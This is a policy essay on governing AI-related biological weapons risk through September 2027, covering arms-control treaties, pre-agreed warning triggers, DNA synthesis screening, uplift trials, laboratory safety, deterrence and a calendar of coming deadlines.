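Lewis understates the danger by claiming that biological weapons have been used only in attacks on a salad bar and a subway car. Japan's army used them in China during the Second World War, and letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. The best-known subway attack, in Tokyo in 1995, involved a nerve agent, which is a chemical weapon.

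Evidence also suggests that narrow agreements can succeed where broad ones fail. *AI and Arms Control* concludes that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible but that states could prohibit particular uses. It cites the ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently as a success, and attempts to limit submarine warfare and the bombing of cities as failures. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement with no verification, but it shows that the two countries can agree on a narrow point about AI and a weapon they both fear.

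*AI Dialogue with China*, from R Street, a US think tank that favours free markets, recommends talking to China but not signing any agreements. It cites the naval treaties that followed the First World War, under which the other members spent years building ships to fit the limits and were left at a disadvantage when Japan withdrew in 1934. The Soviet biological weapons programme is an even closer example of a state exploiting a treaty that others obeyed.

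This objection applies much more to limits on AI models than to a ban on using them for weapons. The United States wouldn't lose anything useful by repeating its promise not to make biological weapons, even if another country broke the same promise. But a country that restricted its best biology models while others didn't could fall behind in medicine and industry. It would want to check that its rivals were complying, so countries would have to let foreigners examine some of the most valuable software in the world.

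Lewis doesn't reject all agreements, and suggests asking what is needed to supplement existing ones such as the convention. This is similar to Amodei's proposal. At the 2027 review conference, the members could declare that Article I covers weapons developed with AI. This wouldn't need a new treaty and, although the convention lacks verification, it would add little that needs verifying. It would also change very little, because the law already covers these weapons. An agreement on testing models or screening DNA would do more, and other countries could check part of it from public laws and published results. Specialists from the United States, China, Russia and India have already endorsed both ideas, but their governments haven't.

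## What would make governance adequate by September 2027?

Adequate governance would need a short list of warning signs, independent people looking for each one, and someone with the authority to act when one appears. Companies could arrange much of this within a few months. Compulsory screening of every customer's DNA orders needs an act of Congress and probably can't take effect by September 2027. Better outbreak detection would probably take longer, though it would also help against natural diseases.

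### Agreeing on the response before the warning

One way to plan is to agree in advance on an observable trigger and the action that will follow it. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, describes how this worked in 2023, after H5N1 bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden immediately. Panjabi's team had already set sustained spread between people as the trigger, and reaching it would have meant committing billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days. The team compared data from nearby emergency rooms with data from earlier years, found no unexpected rise, and told the adviser to wait.

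The trigger guarded against an overreaction as well as a missed emergency. Panjabi wants the same discipline for biological AI and proposes three triggers.

| Trigger | Action that Panjabi pairs with it |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need expert judgement | Independent evaluators test models before release |
| Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern from a DNA supplier, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Developers of biological design tools add watermarks and ways to trace designs |
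| AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | DNA suppliers, makers of benchtop synthesisers and cloud laboratories (which run experiments for remote customers) screen more widely |

These triggers all concern the step from knowledge to physical work, which Panjabi considers the main barrier that AI has not yet removed. A model would not set off any of them by answering a dangerous question.

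The triggers are stronger than the actions they would set off. Independent testing and watermarking detect that something has happened, so they have to be in place beforehand, and someone still has to decide how to respond. Wider screening would reduce the danger directly, but it takes so long to introduce that waiting for proof would be unwise.

The National Academies had already recommended an "if-then" strategy in 2025, which would track the availability and quality of biological data. Because capable models need good data, a trigger based on data could give an earlier warning than any of Panjabi's. In *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a RAND report published on 8 December, Lee (2026) applies the approach to specialised tools and includes steps policymakers can take before a tool reaches a threshold. Lee finds no existing mechanism that ties safeguards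 to specific advances in the technology. Companies' capability thresholds are a partial exception, but each company judges its own models and can change its thresholds.

### One trigger, step by step

Repeating the Active Site trial with current models could test Panjabi's trigger about people without expertise. The answers in the middle column below only illustrate what a complete plan would contain.

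| Question | Possible answer | What is missing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What is the sign? | Novices with AI finish harmless laboratory tasks at least twice as often as novices with only the internet | An agreed number |
| Who looks for it? | A non-profit such as Active Site, in a trial it registers beforehand | A fixed schedule of trials with current models |
| Who decides that it has appeared? | A named official at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, within two weeks | Legal authority for that official |
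| What follows? | Within 30 days, every developer of a comparable model limits the relevant help to verified users | A duty on US developers to comply, and any way to recall open-weight models |
| When do the limits end? | When a trial with the safeguards switched on finds no meaningful uplift | An agreed test for lifting restrictions |

The European Commission comes closest to having the necessary authority, because its AI Office can already order a company to reduce a serious risk in the European market. In the United States, the decision would rest with the companies unless officials improvised, as they did with Fable 5.

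In Active Site's 2025 trial, 6.6% of the internet group finished all three core tasks. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Active Site's trial had 153 people in total and cost $1.9 million. If costs rose in proportion, the larger trial would cost about $8 million, which the leading AI companies could easily afford.

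Time is the tighter constraint. A new trial that took as long as the Active Site trial would have to begin by about 5 February 2027 for its results to be published by the end of September. Most of the Active Site trial's delay came after its last session, so requiring that officials get a preliminary result within a month would save much more time than rushing the laboratory work.

Officials would also have to decide in advance what to do with an unclear result. The 2025 trial neither demonstrated a doubling nor ruled one out. Officials would have done nothing if they had agreed to act only on proof of a doubling, but would have introduced new limits if they had agreed to act unless the trial ruled one out. A sensible compromise would be to impose narrow limits, with an expiry date, while a second trial runs.

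The definition of the trigger must also specify physical work. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) cites controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds produced significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had a frontier model. These results are a reason for concern, but they don't show that the participants could carry out their plans. Unless the definition specifies physical work, some officials might take such results as proof that the trigger has already occurred.

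### Better tests and safer laboratories

SecureBio proposes three steps that would provide some of the missing evidence and a default response:

- Independent evaluators get meaningful access to frontier models.
- Technical bodies standardise biological tests, with the same settings each time, so that a score means the same thing for every model.
- Developers keep advanced biological capabilities from unverified users by default.

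SecureBio acknowledges that policymakers would still have to decide who may declare that a model has crossed a threshold and what should happen next. Panjabi's method is designed to settle those questions in advance, so the proposals work better together. Independent testing might only produce another alarming report if nobody has agreed on how to respond. An agreed response also needs independent testing, because otherwise triggering it would depend on a company reporting bad news about its own product.

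Most of these ideas are about people who intend harm. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published in August 2026, argues for more attention to accidents. AI lets more people attempt more ambitious experiments. If the number of risky experiments doubled and the accident rate per experiment stayed the same, accidents would also double, even if everyone had good intentions.

GovAI is particularly concerned about "gray zone" actors, such as hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories that handle dangerous materials outside the usual safety rules. Accidents can also happen in weapons programmes. Ashish Jha, a contributor to the Belfer Center's study, told Axios that he worries most about "an accidental release from a deliberate program" (*A convergence of biological risks*, 2026).

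GovAI suggests four measures to begin with:

- Require evidence of good laboratory safety before giving anyone managed access to high-risk models and tools.
- Set up a central register of accidents and near misses involving AI and biology.
- Have insurers, research funders and investors check safety standards.
- Write containment standards for self-driving laboratories, including conditions that stop an experiment until someone reviews it.

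The safety requirement could start soonest, because Anthropic and OpenAI already check the organisations that apply for their biology programmes. Stop conditions would partly replace the trained scientist who might have noticed a problem at the bench. A register of near misses would take more work, because people will report their own only if they trust that it won't end their careers.

Insurance is the least developed of the four. NTI's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* explains that insurers can encourage caution through prices and conditions, but that responsibility is hard to divide. A developer understands its model's abilities, a researcher knows why the project exists, and a laboratory decides how to run the work, but nobody sees all three. The threat of a lawsuit would also give these organisations too little reason to prevent the largest harms,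 such as a pandemic, which would cost far more than any of them could pay.

### Different defences for different attackers

RAND's August 2026 report starts from the premise that no single safeguard can stop every attacker. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), the report considers only events at least roughly ten times the scale of COVID-19 and sorts potential attackers into six profiles, from a poorly resourced individual or small group to a state whose science nearly matches America's. A lone attacker may fail without the right information and materials. A state programme can usually get both, but fear of the consequences may deter it. Some ideologically driven groups are easier to disrupt than to deter.

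Axios describes the four aims of RAND's nine measures:

- managing access to information that could help an attacker, including some biological tools and datasets
- disrupting access to the materials needed to make a weapon
- detecting signs of misuse early
- deterring attacks, partly by preparing public health services to respond well

One of the most useful suggestions for the coming year is to combine warning signs from AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies. An AI company might ban a suspicious account while a supplier refuses an odd order from the same person, and neither would know the incidents were connected. Companies could start sharing warnings voluntarily, though a permanent system would need rules on privacy and how long anyone can keep a customer's records.

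RAND's plan can't be complete by September 2027. ScholarPeer reports that the hardest measures need more than four years and that several would be weaker if the United States acted alone. Steph Guerra, the report's lead author, told Axios that AI systems had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds, which is a good reason to begin the slow measures now.

The Belfer Center focuses more on what happens after an attack or accident. Its strategy, "deterrence by resilience", aims to make attackers doubt that a biological weapon would succeed. It combines controls on models and DNA with faster detection, better tracing of an outbreak's origin, and an emergency response prepared in advance.

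The proposals include monitoring wastewater much more widely, using genetic sequencing that can detect unfamiliar pathogens as well as known ones. Private laboratories and manufacturers would form an emergency reserve, modeled on the arrangement that lets the US government call on airlines' aircraft. An early-warning fund would apply trigger-and-action planning to the budget by releasing emergency money automatically, so health officials wouldn't have to wait for Congress to vote while a disease spread.

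Deterrence doesn't prevent accidents, and it may not work on a group that doesn't care about being caught. Early detection would limit the damage in both cases. It would also help in a natural outbreak, so money spent on it wouldn't be wasted if fears about AI turned out to be exaggerated.

### Who would have to act

The table sorts the proposals by whose agreement they need.

| Who has to act | Proposals | What is realistic by September 2027 |
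|---|---|---|
| Companies alone | Publish triggers and responses, admit independent evaluators, verify users of advanced biology, require evidence of laboratory safety, share warnings | All could begin, but companies could later withdraw them |
| A regulator or legislature | Give an official authority to declare a trigger met, require tests before release, screen all DNA orders, run an incident register, pay for outbreak monitoring | Pilot projects and perhaps a new law, though probably not its full enforcement |
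| Several states together | Agree on shared tests and screening standards, and a way to warn each other about biological misuse | Technical agreements between some governments, but probably no binding limits |

Most of what could happen in time therefore depends on companies' consent. The White House Accord could make it easier to check whether they do what they agreed to. Each of the six signatories could put a biological trigger in the minimum standards due on 31 January, name the executive who must act on it, and ask its outside auditor to report whether that person acted. This wouldn't need a new law, but it would leave out Chinese developers, Mistral and the university groups that make most biological AI tools.

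Every proposal faces the limits of national action. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026), by RAND's lead author, argues that access controls and early-warning systems won't work if they cover only half the world, and calls for coordination with China in particular. The AI incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September could carry a biological warning if both governments decided that such a warning counted as an AI incident. Agreeing on that would be much easier than negotiating a treaty.

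### The calendar to September 2027

| Date | Event | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| 7–11 December 2026 | Last session of the Biological Weapons Convention working group | Agreement on a scientific body that could advise on AI |
| 14–16 December 2026 | Meeting of the convention's members | Dates for the 2027 review conference |
| 31 December 2026 | First Accord deadline | An internal safety team, an outside auditor and a published plan that covers biology |
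| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect | Whether the new oversight office has the staff to handle incident reports |
| 3 January 2027 | The new Congress's term begins | New versions of the two DNA screening bills |
| 31 January 2027 | Second Accord deadline | Minimum standards with a biological trigger, and a meeting of independent board members |
| During 2027 | Britain's presidency of the G20 | Shared standards for testing models |
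| 2 August 2027 | EU duties extend to general-purpose models on sale before August 2025 | Whether the developers of older models comply |
| September 2027 | NTI's 18-month period ends | |
| About 11 October 2027 | The US policy on synthetic DNA takes full effect | Enough verified screeners for scientists to keep working |
| Probably late 2027 | Review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention | Money and staff for any new scientific body |

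The full DNA policy and the review conference will probably come just too late. Recent G20 leaders' summits have taken place between September and December, so an agreement there could also miss the deadline.

Congress has the best opportunity to speed up the rules on screening. NTI would allow a year for writing them, but Congress could shorten that by taking the standards NIST is already preparing and applying them to every customer's orders. According to Guerra, the chief executives of all the leading AI companies endorsed an approach to gene synthesis screening in June. But NIST's funding is already uncertain, so a faster law would need to include funding.

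### Costs to research and to poorer laboratories

Supporters of restrictions accept that restrictions have drawbacks. Guerra writes that limiting access to data could slow research that saves lives. According to a separate Belfer Center paper, excessive regulation could slow American innovation in medicine and AI, while weak regulation could permit catastrophic misuse. Anthropic's first filter for Fable 5 was a clear example of the drawbacks of restrictions.

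A narrow trigger would disrupt research less than a permanent restriction because it would leave ordinary work alone until someone had evidence of a particular danger. Officials would also have to justify keeping the limits past an expiry date. Guerra also suggests producing much more biological data for medicine while giving verified scientists access to the most sensitive parts. Some researchers would then get more data in return for the extra checks, though this wouldn't help those who couldn't pass them.

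Those researchers are likely to work at poorer institutions. A large drug company has lawyers and safety officers to complete an application, while a small public laboratory may have neither. GovAI's proposal to require evidence of laboratory safety could widen the gap. It could even backfire, because a laboratory that failed the check could download an open-weight model and work outside both the safety system and the AI company's monitoring.

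The best remedy is to make the checks easier to pass without weakening them. Research funders could pay for safety training and certification, and AI companies could accept certificates from national authorities instead of designing checks around American institutions. Applicants should also get a decision by a fixed date and a chance to appeal, as Bloomfield and colleagues proposed for access to pathogen data.

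### Safeguards that exist only on paper

A company could meet every Accord deadline and be no safer, for instance by publishing a trigger too high for any model to reach. This might be worse than having no policy, because officials who believed the problem was under control would stop looking at it.

Tests of what happens in practice are harder to satisfy with paperwork. Inspectors can place test orders with DNA suppliers, and outside evaluators can repeat a company's safeguard tests without telling it when. Officials can also rehearse their response to a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus and the pandemic that followed. The exercises involved 119 senior officials, analysts and specialists, and were designed to expose difficult decisions and missing capabilities. A similar exercise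 in early 2027 could begin months earlier in the scenario, with an invented trial result showing that AI had doubled novices' success. If the participants couldn't agree on who should act, governments would have found the problem before a real emergency, with time to fix it.

### Would vaccines and early warning protect people better?

Some scientists think controls on models get too much attention. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, argues that defence depends most on being able to counter pandemics of viruses we already know. Kaelber, who works on AI bioengineering and on how viruses move between species, thinks AI makes some engineering tasks easier but can't invent a wholly new virus. On this view, stronger safeguards on frontier models would probably be less effective against biological threats than against hacking, because chatbots aren't the most important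 tools for biological design.

In Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026), Edward You, a former FBI agent who helped develop the first US guidance on DNA screening, calls for at least as much focus on using AI to improve biosecurity as on the threat from AI. The group that wrote the 2010 guidance was better at identifying dangerous sequences than at understanding customers' intentions, and he now thinks it should have included experts in logistics and supplier-customer relationships. That expertise could make screening more useful as AI designs become harder to recognise from their sequences.

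Kaelber's case for pandemic defences is strong because their value doesn't depend on settling the argument about uplift. A vaccine works the same way whether a virus came from an animal, a laboratory accident or an attack. But these defences mostly start to help after people are infected, and many take years to build. Kaelber may also underestimate the importance of frontier models, since agents are letting people use specialised tools they couldn't run before.

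The two approaches compete less for money than the argument suggests, because AI companies pay for most safeguards on their own models, while governments pay for most outbreak monitoring and emergency vaccine capacity. But they do compete for politicians' attention, and Congress could easily treat a promise from six AI companies as a reason to put off spending on public health. The slowest defences will not be ready by September 2027 in any case, so the test for that date is whether governments have funded them and started building.
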